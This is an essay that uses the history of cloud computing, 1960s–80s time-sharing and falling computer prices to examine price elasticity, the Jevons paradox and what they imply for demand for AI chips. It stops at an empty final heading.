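# What the history of cloud computing suggests about the growth of AI compute demand

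## How price, use and hardware purchases are connected

In cloud computing, customers rent computers over a network, for an hour or a year, from a company that owns the buildings and servers and pays for the power. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, and Microsoft and Google followed. These very large cloud companies, called hyperscalers, are now also among the biggest buyers of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built them to draw images on screens. "Compute" means the amount of calculation rather than the number of machines that do it.

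Compute has become far cheaper over the decades, and people have used far more of it. Many investors and chipmakers expect AI to repeat this pattern, with demand for AI chips rising as the cost of running AI falls. They may be right, but lower prices can lead people to use more compute without spending more on it, and people can spend more on it without buying more machines.

### Owning a server and renting one

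A firm that buys a server pays for it in advance, however much it ends up using the machine. It also has to own enough servers for its busiest hour, because an online shop loses orders if its website fails during a sale. Suppose a shop needs 10 servers for twenty hours of the day and 50 servers for four hours in the evening. It uses 400 server-hours a day, but its 50 servers can supply 1,200. Its utilization, the share of available capacity that does useful work, is one third. If each server costs 10 cents an hour over its lifetime, counting purchase, power and upkeep, the shop pays 30 cents for every useful hour.

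The shop could instead rent on-demand capacity, using 10 servers by day and 50 in the evening with no advance commitment, and pay for only 400 server-hours. Renting is then cheaper than owning at any price below 30 cents an hour, which is three times the owner's hourly cost. *A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that a new internet service that rents also no longer has to forecast its own popularity, and so avoids wasting machines by overestimating demand or turning customers away by underestimating it. The paper added that 1,000 servers for one hour cost no more than one server for 1,000 hours, so a calculation that would have taken six weeks can finish in about an hour.

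Many customers choose a committed contract, which means renting capacity for months or years. The rate is usually lower, but they again have to pay for hours when the capacity sits idle.

Somebody still has to own enough machines for the peak. A cloud company serves many customers from the same machines, so it can need fewer than the customers would need separately if their peaks come at different times, as when a shop is busy in the evening and a bank runs its calculations at night. Sharing machines helps much less when everybody is busy at once.

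GPU owners face the same problem today. Chatbot questions arrive in bursts and people expect immediate answers, so operators of live AI services keep spare GPUs ready and accept low average use, according to *Valve* (2026), a paper on running AI models in production. Even a modest safety margin is expensive. In a worked example in *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026), an operator that never loads its GPUs beyond 80% needs 1,250 of them to do the work of 1,000.

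Measured utilization runs well below 80%. *DeepShare* (2026) reports average use of 19.8% over a week on a university cluster of 219 GPUs, where most jobs arrived in the daytime, and cites production studies with figures between 25% and 52%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a shared cluster whose GPUs ran at 29% while the median job that requested several GPUs at once waited two days in the queue. At Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, users requested about 43% of the available GPU-hours, according to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026). That figure counts hours requested, not how hard the chips worked, so it is only loosely comparable with the others. Over the same period, Alibaba enlarged the cluster from 111,321 GPUs to 155,410, which shows that hardware purchases can grow quickly while more than half of the capacity goes unrequested.

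### Elasticity and spending

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each one percent fall in price. Economists often write it as a positive number, ε (epsilon), and a simple demand formula with a constant elasticity is

Q = A × p^(−ε)

Q is the quantity bought, such as the number of requests to a website or an AI model, and p is the price of each request. A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers, the quality of the product and what customers are used to. A 1% price cut increases requests by about 0.5% if ε = 0.5 and by about 1.5% if ε = 1.5.

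Multiply both sides by the price and the formula gives total spending:

p × Q = A × p^(1−ε)

When the price falls, total spending falls if ε is below 1 (the exponent is positive), rises if ε is above 1 (the exponent is negative), and stays the same if ε is exactly 1 (the exponent is zero). For example, halving the price at ε = 0.5 multiplies requests by 1.41 and total spending by 0.71. At ε = 1.5, it multiplies requests by 2.83 and spending by 1.41.

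Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a paper on cryptocurrencies whose computers also do AI calculations, proves that for any smooth, falling demand curve, the slope of spending with respect to price equals Q × (1 − ε), where Q is the quantity bought and ε is the price elasticity of demand. A lower price therefore raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1. Pass assumes this is true of demand for running AI models, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. The assumption is plausible, but Pass does not measure the elasticity. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, collected estimates for rented cloud machines that range from about 0.5 to 1.2.

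The formula also keeps ε the same at every price, which real demand may not do. Hull and Sattath work through a straight-line demand curve, on which elasticity changes with price. On that curve, customers respond strongly to cuts while the price is high, but near a price of zero they already have almost everything they want, so further cuts do little. An elasticity measured over a 10% price cut is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a 90% cut.

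### Cheaper hardware and more efficient software

The price of a request to an AI model can fall because hardware gets cheaper or because engineers find a way to answer requests with less hardware. The customer sees the same lower price either way, but the difference matters to a chipmaker because the second reduces the hardware needed for each request.

Let r be the price of one unit of computation, for instance an hour on a GPU, and let h be the computation that each request needs. If sellers pass their costs on, the price of a request is p = r × h. The total computation that customers end up demanding, H, is the number of requests times the computation in each:

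H = h × Q = h × A × (r × h)^(−ε) = A × h^(1−ε) × r^(−ε)

The exponent on r is −ε, which is negative if customers respond to price at all, so cheaper hardware raises the amount of computation they buy. The exponent on h is 1 − ε, the same as for spending, so software that needs less computation per request raises total computation only if ε is above 1.

Suppose a service uses 1,000 GPU-hours a day at $2 each, and ε is 0.5. If the rent falls to $1, requests rise 41%, and the service uses 1,414 GPU-hours a day and pays $1,414 instead of $2,000. If the rent stays at $2 and engineers halve the computation in each request, requests also rise 41%, but they take only 707 GPU-hours, which again cost $1,414. Spending is the same in both cases, but the service uses twice as many GPU-hours in the first.

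| What halves | ε | Requests | Computation (H) | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation (r) | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Price of computation (r) | 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |
| Computation per request (h) | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Computation per request (h) | 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |

Energy economists have used the same structure for decades. The fuel cost of driving a kilometre is the price of fuel divided by the kilometres a car gets from a litre, so cheaper petrol and a more efficient engine should have the same effect on how far people drive. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) accept this as a starting point in *The Rebound Effect*, then list its problems. Efficient equipment often costs more to buy, which dampens the response, though they note that efficiency gains in computing have tended to come with cheaper machines. Expected use can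 also affect efficiency. People who expect to drive a lot choose efficient cars, and by the same logic a company that expects billions of requests has the most reason to pay engineers to reduce h. When h falls alongside heavy use, the fall is therefore partly a result of that use.

### From computation to machines

H measures calculation, and chipmakers sell chips. The number of chips that a given amount of computation takes, N, depends on how much one chip can do, k, and on its utilization, u:

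N = H ÷ (k × u)

Suppose a new generation of chips does twice the work at the same price per chip. The price of computation halves, so H rises 1.41 times at ε = 0.5 and 2.83 times at ε = 1.5. Because each chip does twice the work, the number of chips changes to only 0.71 or 1.41 times what it was. If the maker had instead halved the price of the old chip, it would have sold 1.41 or 2.83 times as many. Much of the long fall in the cost of computing has come from faster chips, so the amount of computation can grow rapidly while the number of machines stays flat.

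Better utilization has the same effect as a faster chip. A cloud company that moves its servers from one-third busy to two-thirds busy gets twice as much work from each machine, and if it passes on the saving, the price of useful computation halves. Renting therefore had two opposing effects on server purchases from the start. It made computing cheaper, which raised use, but it also filled idle machines, so the same work needed fewer servers.

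According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), data-centre workloads grew by 340% while energy use grew by only 20% to 70%. This suggests that computing work can grow much faster than the physical inputs it uses, though the ratio of workload growth to chip growth could be quite different.

Chip sales can fall even when use does not, because chips last for years. A data centre with 1,000 chips that each last five years buys 200 a year to maintain its capacity. If its needs grow by 10% one year, it buys 300 that year. If its needs then hold steady at the new level, it goes back to buying 200. Its purchases have fallen by a third, although it is using as much computation as before.

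### Jevons, coal and the rebound effect

The idea that efficiency can raise total use dates back at least to 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried about how long Britain's cheap coal would last. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption, in response to the common argument that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply.

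Jevons argued that the coal an industry burns is the number of works times the coal each one uses. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits in the trade rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the old ones have saved. Where that doesn't happen within one trade, cheaper iron stimulates other trades that also burn coal. Jevons pointed to Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount and total coal use rose tenfold. He also cited Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which used so much fuel that it was too expensive to run and so consumed no coal, whereas later, more economical engines created a market.

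Jevons limited the claim to industry. He thought households could burn less coal by giving up some comfort, and that most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that in 1936 John Maynard Keynes found the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated". The part about efficiency survived and is now called the Jevons paradox.

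In the formula above, h is coal per ton of iron, and Jevons was in effect arguing that ε is greater than 1 for industrial coal. When ε is between 0 and 1, greater efficiency still reduces total energy use, but part of the saving is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Economists call this the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if the owner runs it more and uses up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%.

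The same calculation applies to the halving of h in the table. If customers did not respond, computation would fall to 0.5 of its old level. At ε = 0.5 it falls only to 0.71, a partial rebound that cancels 41% of the expected saving. At ε = 1.5 it rises to 1.41, a rebound of 183%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, or "backfire" in the energy literature.

For energy, the measured rebounds are mostly partial. Gillingham and colleagues put the direct effect for driving and household electricity at 5% to 40%, and a review of the evidence by CCCEP (2015) gives best guesses of 10% to 30% for both car travel and home heating. One reason is that people reach a point where they don't want more. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that the rebound from a better heating system should fade quickly once rooms are warmer than about 22°C. But these figures are for households, which Jevons left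 out of his argument. The claim about growth across a whole economy is much harder to test. Gillingham and colleagues see little support for backfire, but they also say that the evidence on this channel is thin. It is also unclear at what point people would have enough computation.

The label is now attached to almost any product that becomes cheaper and sells more, which happens at any positive ε. Even careful work uses more than one definition. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the market for AI language models, first describes the paradox as falling prices raising the quantity demanded, and later defines it more strictly as falling costs raising total spending. The stricter test works for software efficiency because, with r fixed, computation and spending rise or fall together. If r is falling, computation can grow while spending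 shrinks.

### When demand moves for other reasons

Jevons's Scottish figures, like most evidence about AI, don't separate the effect of lower prices from growth in demand that would have happened anyway. If coal had been the entire cost of iron, ε would have to be about 3.1 for cutting the coal used per ton to one third to produce a tenfold rise in coal use. Coal was only part of the cost, so the price of iron fell by less and the elasticity would have to be even higher. It is more likely that demand also grew for other reasons, which the formula represents as an increase in A. Britain was building railways, for example, and would have wanted more iron even at the old price.

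A price response is a movement along the demand curve, in which the price falls and people buy more while everything else stays the same. A shift in demand is a change in A, which can happen without a change in price. Better products, changing habits and new software that uses the machines all cause shifts. Price responses and shifts often happen together. In a study of new washing machines that Gillingham and colleagues describe, households did more laundry after getting efficient models, but the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the lower running cost.

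AI has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Companies measure and bill the use of language models in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on the models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". Those two figures cover different periods, but the article also cites the consultancy Bain, which found that in the year to December 2025 token costs halved while the number of tokens used grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level.

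If the whole rise were a response to price, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But Bain's analysts also say that companies moved to newer models and that each query now takes more tokens, because AI agents handle longer tasks. If the true elasticity were 1.1, halving the price would explain a 2.1-fold rise, and other causes would account for the remaining factor of 2.6. Growth from those other causes might continue or stop, regardless of further price cuts.

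The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid about the same average price per token through 2025, even though the price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, had dropped by a factor of 1,000 in two years, because customers had moved to better models. Anyone who compared use with the average price paid would have missed the fall in the quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a given level of performance. Shortages can be even more misleading, because rents and use rise together when a popular new product makes everybody want GPUs at once.

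The usual remedy is to look for price differences unrelated to how much people want the product. Demirer and colleagues first compared all the freely downloadable models in their data and got an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. When they compared companies selling the same model at different prices, the elasticity rose to about 1.1. Some of that response is customers switching sellers, which doesn't add to total use, so the elasticity of the whole market should be lower. But these are reactions to day-to-day price differences, and a firm may need years to reorganize its work around cheap computation, so the long-run response could be larger. Gillingham and colleagues think this is probably true of energy prices, though they trust the long-run estimates less.

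## Renting computer time before the cloud, 1961 to 1985

Companies rented computation long before Amazon offered servers by the hour. IBM opened its first service bureau in 1932, as Campbell-Kelly (2009) recounts in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service*. Customers brought in their data, the bureau ran it through punched-card machines, and the customers collected the results. Each transaction usually cost more than it would have on the customer's own machine, so bureaus suited customers with too little work to keep one busy. Mainframes, the electronic computers of the 1950s and 1960s, also favoured sharing, because they cost too much for most users and large ones were better value than small ones.

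### Large machines and Grosch's law

Buyers relied on a rule of thumb, named after the computer scientist Herbert Grosch, that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. By this rule, a machine that costs twice as much does four times the work, so each calculation costs half as much. Suppose ten firms each have $100,000 to spend. If each buys its own computer, each gets one unit of power. If they pool their money to buy one $1 million computer, they get 100 units, or 10 per firm.

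In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, an MIT thesis, Selwyn (1970) looked for economies of scale in data on nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms, inferring the efficient machine size from the sizes firms used. He found evidence of them, possibly extending beyond the largest machines of the day. Yet most installed computers were fairly small. Managers wanted control of their own machine, and moving programs to a different system was expensive. Selwyn concluded that sharing a larger machine would save money only if the added costs, such as telephone lines and more complex software, were less than the savings from its size.

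### How time-sharing worked and what it cost

Most computers of the period ran jobs in batches. A programmer punched a program onto cards, an operator queued it with other people's jobs, and the output came back hours or days later. Time-sharing let many people type commands at terminals connected to one computer, which switched between their programs so quickly that each person seemed to have it to themselves.

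A group at MIT under Fernando Corbató demonstrated an early time-sharing system in November 1961. *The MAC System* (Fano, 1964) describes its successor, which ran on an IBM 7094 and served up to 24 people at once. A supervisory program stayed in one bank of the computer's memory. It took commands from the terminals, copied each user's program into the other bank when its turn came, and then moved it out to a magnetic drum to make room for the next.

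Fano published the record of a 63-minute session in which he wrote, corrected and ran a program to find prime numbers. The session used 1.3 minutes of computer time, about 2% of the machine's time, so 24 people working at that rate would have kept the machine about half busy. Switching between users took up part of the 1.3 minutes. Loading the finished program, for example, took 5.1 seconds of processing and another 1.2 seconds of copying between drum and memory.

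Commercial services started in 1965, mostly for scientists and engineers. At the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), people who had run these companies recalled that the founders of National CSS had no idea what to charge and copied General Electric's rate of 40 cents per second of processor time. They added $5 or $10 per hour of connection (their memories differ) and a fee for storage. At those rates, a session like Fano's would have cost about $31 for processing, plus the connection charge.

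National CSS at one point took in $60,000 a month from a computer that cost $65,000 a month, even though the machine was running at full capacity. The operating system was using about 70% of the processor, and customers paid only for the rest. The engineers set out to cut that overhead to 20%, which would give the company 2.7 times as much processor time to sell without buying another machine.

### The computer utility

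In a 1961 lecture, John McCarthy, then a professor at MIT, described a "community utility" that would supply computing power where and when customers needed it, and in the amount they needed. Robert Fano compared the computers of 1964 to early steam engines, which were powerful but could not help individuals with their daily work until electricity distributed the power. He expected a computer utility to let its customers share programs and data and work together on the same design, as well as run calculations.

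Salespeople at the time-sharing firms argued that companies had no more reason to run their own computers than to run their own power stations. Manley Irwin, an economist at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote in 1966 that data centres would probably sell computing power to the general public within a decade. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* quotes an expectation at General Electric, then the leading time-sharing supplier, that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own generating plant.

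Some people extended the comparison to regulation. If the average cost of a service keeps falling as the supplier grows, the largest supplier can undercut the others until it is a monopoly, which is a common argument for regulating electricity companies. Selwyn's thesis examined whether computing had these falling average costs, after the FCC had opened an inquiry into the links between computers and communications.

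The comparison depended on large machines remaining the cheapest source of computation. According to *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017), the term "computer utility" also never had a precise definition, so it is hard to say exactly what its supporters got wrong. McCarthy's forecast about time-sharing is easier to check. In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future* (McCarthy, 1983), he recalled thinking that it would be the dominant way of using computers by 1965. At Stanford, where he later worked, undergraduate computing did not switch to time-sharing until 1976. He attributed the delay partly to the extra computing that time-sharing turned out to need and to IBM's failure to build the necessary hardware features into most of its machines before the mid-1970s.

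### Two decades of growth

Early revenue forecasts were also too optimistic about timing. Datapro's *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1970) estimated that the industry had earned $70 million in 1968 and would earn around $2 billion in 1975. But by the time the guide appeared, nearly half of the almost 200 companies in the business a year earlier had closed, merged or given up on time-sharing. Time magazine reported a consultant's finding that 42% of 102 software and computer services firms lost money in 1969. Shares in University Computing, one of the best-known suppliers, fell from $186 to $17.

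Campbell-Kelly thinks that on-demand computing was especially exposed to recessions, because firms could cut it as easily as they cut business travel. But Chris Brook, who worked at General Electric's service, recalled at the museum's workshop that GE's revenue jumped when a recession began, because customers shut down in-house computing to get it off their books. One firm's experience can't settle the matter, but both effects are plausible, since a company can quickly stop renting and can also rent to avoid buying a machine.

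The industry recovered and grew for another decade. Tymshare, founded in 1964, grew from $28 million of revenue in 1974 to $160 million in 1979, partly by buying other firms. Datapro's *All About Time-Sharing and Remote Computing Services* (1981) put the growth of the whole remote computing market, which included batch jobs sent over telephone lines, at about 22% a year. The five largest suppliers had combined revenue of about $1.4 billion in 1979, or 26% of the market, which implies a total of roughly $5.5 billion. ADAPSO's *Fourteenth Annual Survey of the Computer Services Industry* (1980) put all US computer services at about $9.5 billion. No supplier had more than 7% of the remote computing market, so the monopoly regulators had worried about never appeared.

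Later writers have often treated time-sharing as a failure. MIT Technology Review's *Just Another Online Fad—or the Biggest Revolution Since the Internet?* (2009), for example, listed time-sharing utilities among earlier failed attempts at on-demand computing. The forecasts for time-sharing did fail, but Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008) show in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* that the business was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s.

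### Did renting reduce sales of computers?

Sharing computers may have led customers to buy fewer of them. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz tested this with annual US data from 1958 to 1978. They regressed the logarithm of the number of computers shipped each year on the average price of a computer, the size of the economy, and a time trend whose slope could change in 1965, when commercial time-sharing began. With price and the economy held constant, shipments grew by about 20% a year before the change and about 11% a year after it, a statistically significant difference. If the earlier trend had continued, shipments in 1978 would have been more than three times as high.

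The paper describes this as consistent with time-sharing having slowed sales, but not as proof. There are good reasons to doubt that it did. IBM's computer revenue in 1967 was $2.3 billion, about 74% of the market, so the whole market was worth about $3.1 billion. Time-sharing revenue in 1968 was about 2% of that, far too little to have halved the growth of shipments in the 1960s. The effect could have been larger in the 1970s, when much more computing was rented, but the model fits a single trend to the whole period after 1964. Growth in a young industry also tends to slow even without a substitute.

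The same regression gives a price elasticity of about 0.4, so lower prices on their own would have reduced spending on hardware. However, the regression uses the average price of a computer without adjusting for quality, and that average falls when buyers choose smaller computers, even if no model gets cheaper.

Suppliers of rented computing may also have needed few new machines because they kept their old ones for so long. Tymshare ran one model for 20 years and bought used machines for parts. GE's last three old computers shut down in 2009, after about 40 years.

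### Why customers went back to owning

Datapro warned in 1970 that many customers would leave for small computers of their own. The first to leave bought minicomputers, which were cheap enough for a single department. Others left as better software let them run time-sharing in-house, and then the personal computer (PC) arrived. Ann Hardy of Tymshare told the Computer History Museum workshop that Grosch's law "was repealed", meaning that a small computer no longer gave much less calculation per dollar than a large one. This removed the main economic reason for sharing.

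Sharing a computer still had disadvantages. The standard terminals of 1970 printed 10 to 15 characters a second, so a page of 2,000 characters took two or three minutes. Faster terminals appeared later, but customers still paid for the connection, and telephone charges could be the largest part of the bill. High utilization benefited the supplier, but a busy system responded slowly, and a full one turned people away until somebody logged off.

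The price of renting also fell more slowly than the price of hardware. Workshop participants remembered staff taking up a growing share of costs as machines got cheaper. Suppose a small computer costs $3,000 and renting costs $15 an hour, of which $5 pays for hardware and $10 for staff and telephone lines. Buying pays off after 200 hours of use. If hardware then becomes four times cheaper, the computer costs $750, but the rent drops only to $11.25 because staff and telephone lines still cost $10. Buying now pays off after 67 hours.

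By the early 1980s, according to Campbell-Kelly, time-sharing cost $10 to $20 an hour and a regular user might pay $300 a month, so a PC would pay for itself in well under a year. At $15 an hour, $300 bought 20 hours a month, or about an hour per working day, so the PC was the better deal even for someone who left it idle the rest of the time.

INPUT's *Successful RCS Strategies for the Mid-1980s* (1984), a market research report on remote computing services, found that financial modelling, budgeting and graphics had been hit hardest. One of its charts still forecasts growth in remote computing from $5.2 billion in 1983 to $18.4 billion in 1988, although the accompanying text gives the same figures for PCs. Campbell-Kelly dates the end of time-sharing to 1983–84, while the workshop participants described a decline from the mid-1980s to almost nothing by 1990. McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare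 in 1984.

Services that sold something besides processor time did better. Interactive Data Corporation, which sold financial data, kept growing through the early 1980s, and ADP was still the world's largest payroll company in 2009. Customers could replace rented processor time with a computer on their desks much more easily than they could replace the data or the payroll expertise.

The move to PCs raised the number of machines needed for a given amount of work, because each owner had a whole computer and used it for only part of the day. INPUT counted 4 million installed PCs in 1983 and expected 35 million by 1988. Computer use could also grow, because an extra hour cost $10 or more on a time-sharing service but almost nothing on a PC. People could try things, such as spreadsheets, that they might not have paid for by the hour.

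## Cheaper computers and the uses nobody forecast, 1950 to 2005

The personal computers that ended time-sharing were one result of a fall in the cost of calculation that began in the 1940s. The economist William Nordhaus thinks this decline is the fastest productivity gain on record for any good or service. It is also the best-documented case of computation getting cheaper, so it is the natural place to look for how buyers respond to lower prices.

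### The falling cost of a calculation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the PCs of 2006. He estimated the cost of a standard amount of calculation on each, including the purchase price, interest, wear and running costs. No single speed test works for both an adding machine and a PC, so he linked several, starting with the time taken to add two numbers, then formulas that also count memory, and then modern benchmark programs.

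Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates of decline, which the table converts to ordinary yearly falls.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Times cheaper after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 1.06 |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 91 |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 70 |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 38 |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 9 |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 1,700 |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 440 |

At these rates, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 70 billion between 1945 and 2000. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the price kept falling after Nordhaus's data end, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

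The price per calculation fell more slowly in 1975–85, when the PC arrived, than in any other decade after the war. For new users, this price mattered less than the price of the cheapest useful machine. A department with a minicomputer could already calculate fairly cheaply, but a hobbyist with $400 couldn't buy a computer until one sold for that price.

Nordhaus assumed that every machine works 2,000 hours a year, so his series doesn't capture changes in utilization. It also covers only calculation, while people buy whole computers. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. Partly for this reason, the official US price index for computers and peripherals fell by only about 17% a year between 1969 and 2004, compared with about 40% in Nordhaus's series over almost the same period.

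### How much more people bought

Improving quality makes elasticity hard to measure. If a company spends $1 million a year on computers regardless of price, it gets twice as much calculation when the price of calculation halves. An economist comparing quantity with price will then find an elasticity of exactly 1, even though the company did not change any decision. The choice of price index also affects the answer. If spending on computers grows by 10% a year and we attribute all of that growth to falling prices, the official index implies an elasticity of about 1.5 and Nordhaus's series implies about 1.2.

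In 1967 Gregory Chow, then an economist at IBM, published *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers*, the first serious attempt to estimate how demand for computers responded to price. He used the multiplication speed, memory size and memory access time of computers from 1955 to 1965 to work out how much of each price reflected quality. He then modelled the total stock of computers as moving gradually towards a level that depended on price and national income, and estimated a long-run price elasticity of about 1.4. The main weakness is that he had only about a decade of annual figures, from an industry growing from almost nothing. The stock would have risen steeply even at a constant price as firms learned how to use computers, and so few observations can't separate that growth from the response to price with much confidence.

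Chow's estimate is far above the 0.4 that Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz found for 1958 to 1978, but they counted machines and Chow counted quality-adjusted computing. Both could be right, because buyers can meet most of their extra demand with better machines instead of more machines.

Buyers' response to price may also have changed as the market matured. Tam (1996), in *Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing*, modeled US mainframe purchases from 1955 to 1984 as a function of both price and gradual adoption, and found that the price elasticity of demand was not constant. According to Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, Gurbaxani and Mendelson concluded in 1990 that falling prices accounted for the vast majority of the growth in computer purchases by the 1980s.

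Hitt and Brynjolfsson's own data come from 367 large US firms between 1988 and 1992. The price of computers halved in that time, and the firms' stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew 3.7 times. If falling prices caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 1.8, or about 1.5 after allowing for growth in the firms' total output. But Hitt and Brynjolfsson had no price data for these years, so they took an older index and assumed that prices kept falling at the same rate, just under 20% a year. The effect of a price that falls at a constant rate can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grows steadily, such as the quality of software or the number of workers who can type. Hitt and Brynjolfsson acknowledge that their method assumes demand would have stayed the same if prices had.

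In *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996), Erik Brynjolfsson also tried to measure what buyers gained. He estimated the demand curve from US government data and used it to calculate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. He put the surplus at $50 billion to $70 billion for 1987, and the value of information technology to consumers at about three times its cost.

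The surplus estimate can be converted into a rough elasticity. On the constant-elasticity curve, with ε above 1, surplus equals spending divided by (ε − 1), so a surplus of three times spending implies an elasticity of about 1.3. If the "three times" includes the spending itself, the surplus is only twice spending and the elasticity is 1.5. The calculation depends heavily on the shape of the curve at prices far above any that buyers in the data faced, and on the same assumption that the demand curve did not shift while prices fell.

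A constant-elasticity demand curve also implies that some people will buy at any price, which poorly describes a product that households didn't own before the 1970s. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, by Greenwood and Kopecky, used a model in which people buy no computers if the price is high enough, and put the gain from PCs at 2% to 3% of consumer spending. Manufacturers' revenue can be modest even when users gain a lot, because the gain is money that buyers were willing to spend but didn't have to.

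The best evidence on how method affects these estimates comes from small servers, the machines that run a department's files and printers. Van Reenen (2004), in *Is there a market for work group servers?*, estimated demand from data on individual server models, including their transaction prices, sales and features, and got an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.6. Aggregate data gave 1 to 1.3, which he considers an overestimate. Most of the other figures here come from aggregate data, so they may be too high for the same reason. But Van Reenen was asking an antitrust question, whether a dominant seller would lose buyers if it raised its price, so his estimate is weak evidence about uses that might appear after ten years of falling prices. Estimates for single products can also overstate how much total demand responds to price. Stavins, in *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry*,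 found that demand for PCs was more elastic for new models and new firms, but much of that response is buyers switching brands.

The price elasticity of demand can also be checked more crudely, without regressions. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The share rose 23-fold while the price of calculation fell 70-billion-fold. If price were the only cause, an elasticity of about 1.1 would account for the rise. The elasticity may have been closer to 1 in the late 1990s. Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, note that investment in information technology stayed at a largely constant share of the US economy while the quality-adjusted price of a typical computer fell by about two thirds in five years.

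I would put little weight on the second digit of any of these numbers.

Together, they suggest that lower prices kept spending on computers steady or raised it modestly, while the amount of calculation grew enormously. Spending also grew because people kept finding new uses for computers.

### Uses that planners missed

Intel built the first microprocessor to run a calculator. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021) recounts that the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel in 1969 for a set of special-purpose chips, and the engineer Ted Hoff proposed one general chip that software could adapt to many tasks. Six years later Ed Roberts, who ran a small electronics company in Albuquerque, put a later Intel chip into a $379 kit called the Altair. Roberts promised his bank 400 sales and received about 4,000 orders. The assembled machine was a box with lights and switches but no keyboard, screen or software.

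Established companies did not foresee the market much better. Steve Wozniak offered a design for a small computer to his employer, Hewlett-Packard, and was told that "HP doesn't want to be in that kind of a market." He and Steve Jobs founded Apple instead. Enthusiasts were wrong too. Lee Felsenstein, who led the best-known hobbyist club, was sure that the Altair's design would become the standard, but it lost to ready-made machines such as the Apple II.

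The usual explanation for the Apple II's success is the spreadsheet. Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, wanted a table that would recalculate itself whenever he changed a number. He and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, which went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies and gave managers a reason to buy a machine that many people had considered a toy.

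VisiCalc explains only part of Apple's early growth. Langlois gives Apple's revenue as almost $8 million in 1978, $48 million in 1979 and $117 million in 1980. Apple's financial year ended in September, so the sixfold jump in 1979 happened before anybody could buy VisiCalc. An often-repeated estimate is that 25,000 of the 130,000 Apple computers sold by September 1980, about one in five, went to people who wanted the program. That is a large share for one piece of software, but it implies that most of the sales had other causes.

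The use was not entirely new either, since some of the spreadsheet's customers moved their budgets and financial models over from time-sharing services. Few people had expected managers to do the calculations themselves, several times in an afternoon. Ben Rosen, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, was an exception. He wrote in July 1979 that VisiCalc might drive sales of the computers it ran on.

Email is a clearer example of an unforeseen use. The US Defense Department's research agency funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, mainly so that researchers could use each other's computers remotely. By 1973, email made up about three quarters of the network's traffic.

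Some of the most popular stories about failed forecasts are false. There is no good evidence that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that the world needed only five computers. IBM traces the line to a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for the IBM 701. The company had expected five orders and got 18. That was still an underestimate, but by a factor of less than four, for one very expensive product. Ken Olsen, who ran the minicomputer maker DEC, supposedly said in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer controlling the house.

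### Remembered successes and forgotten capacity

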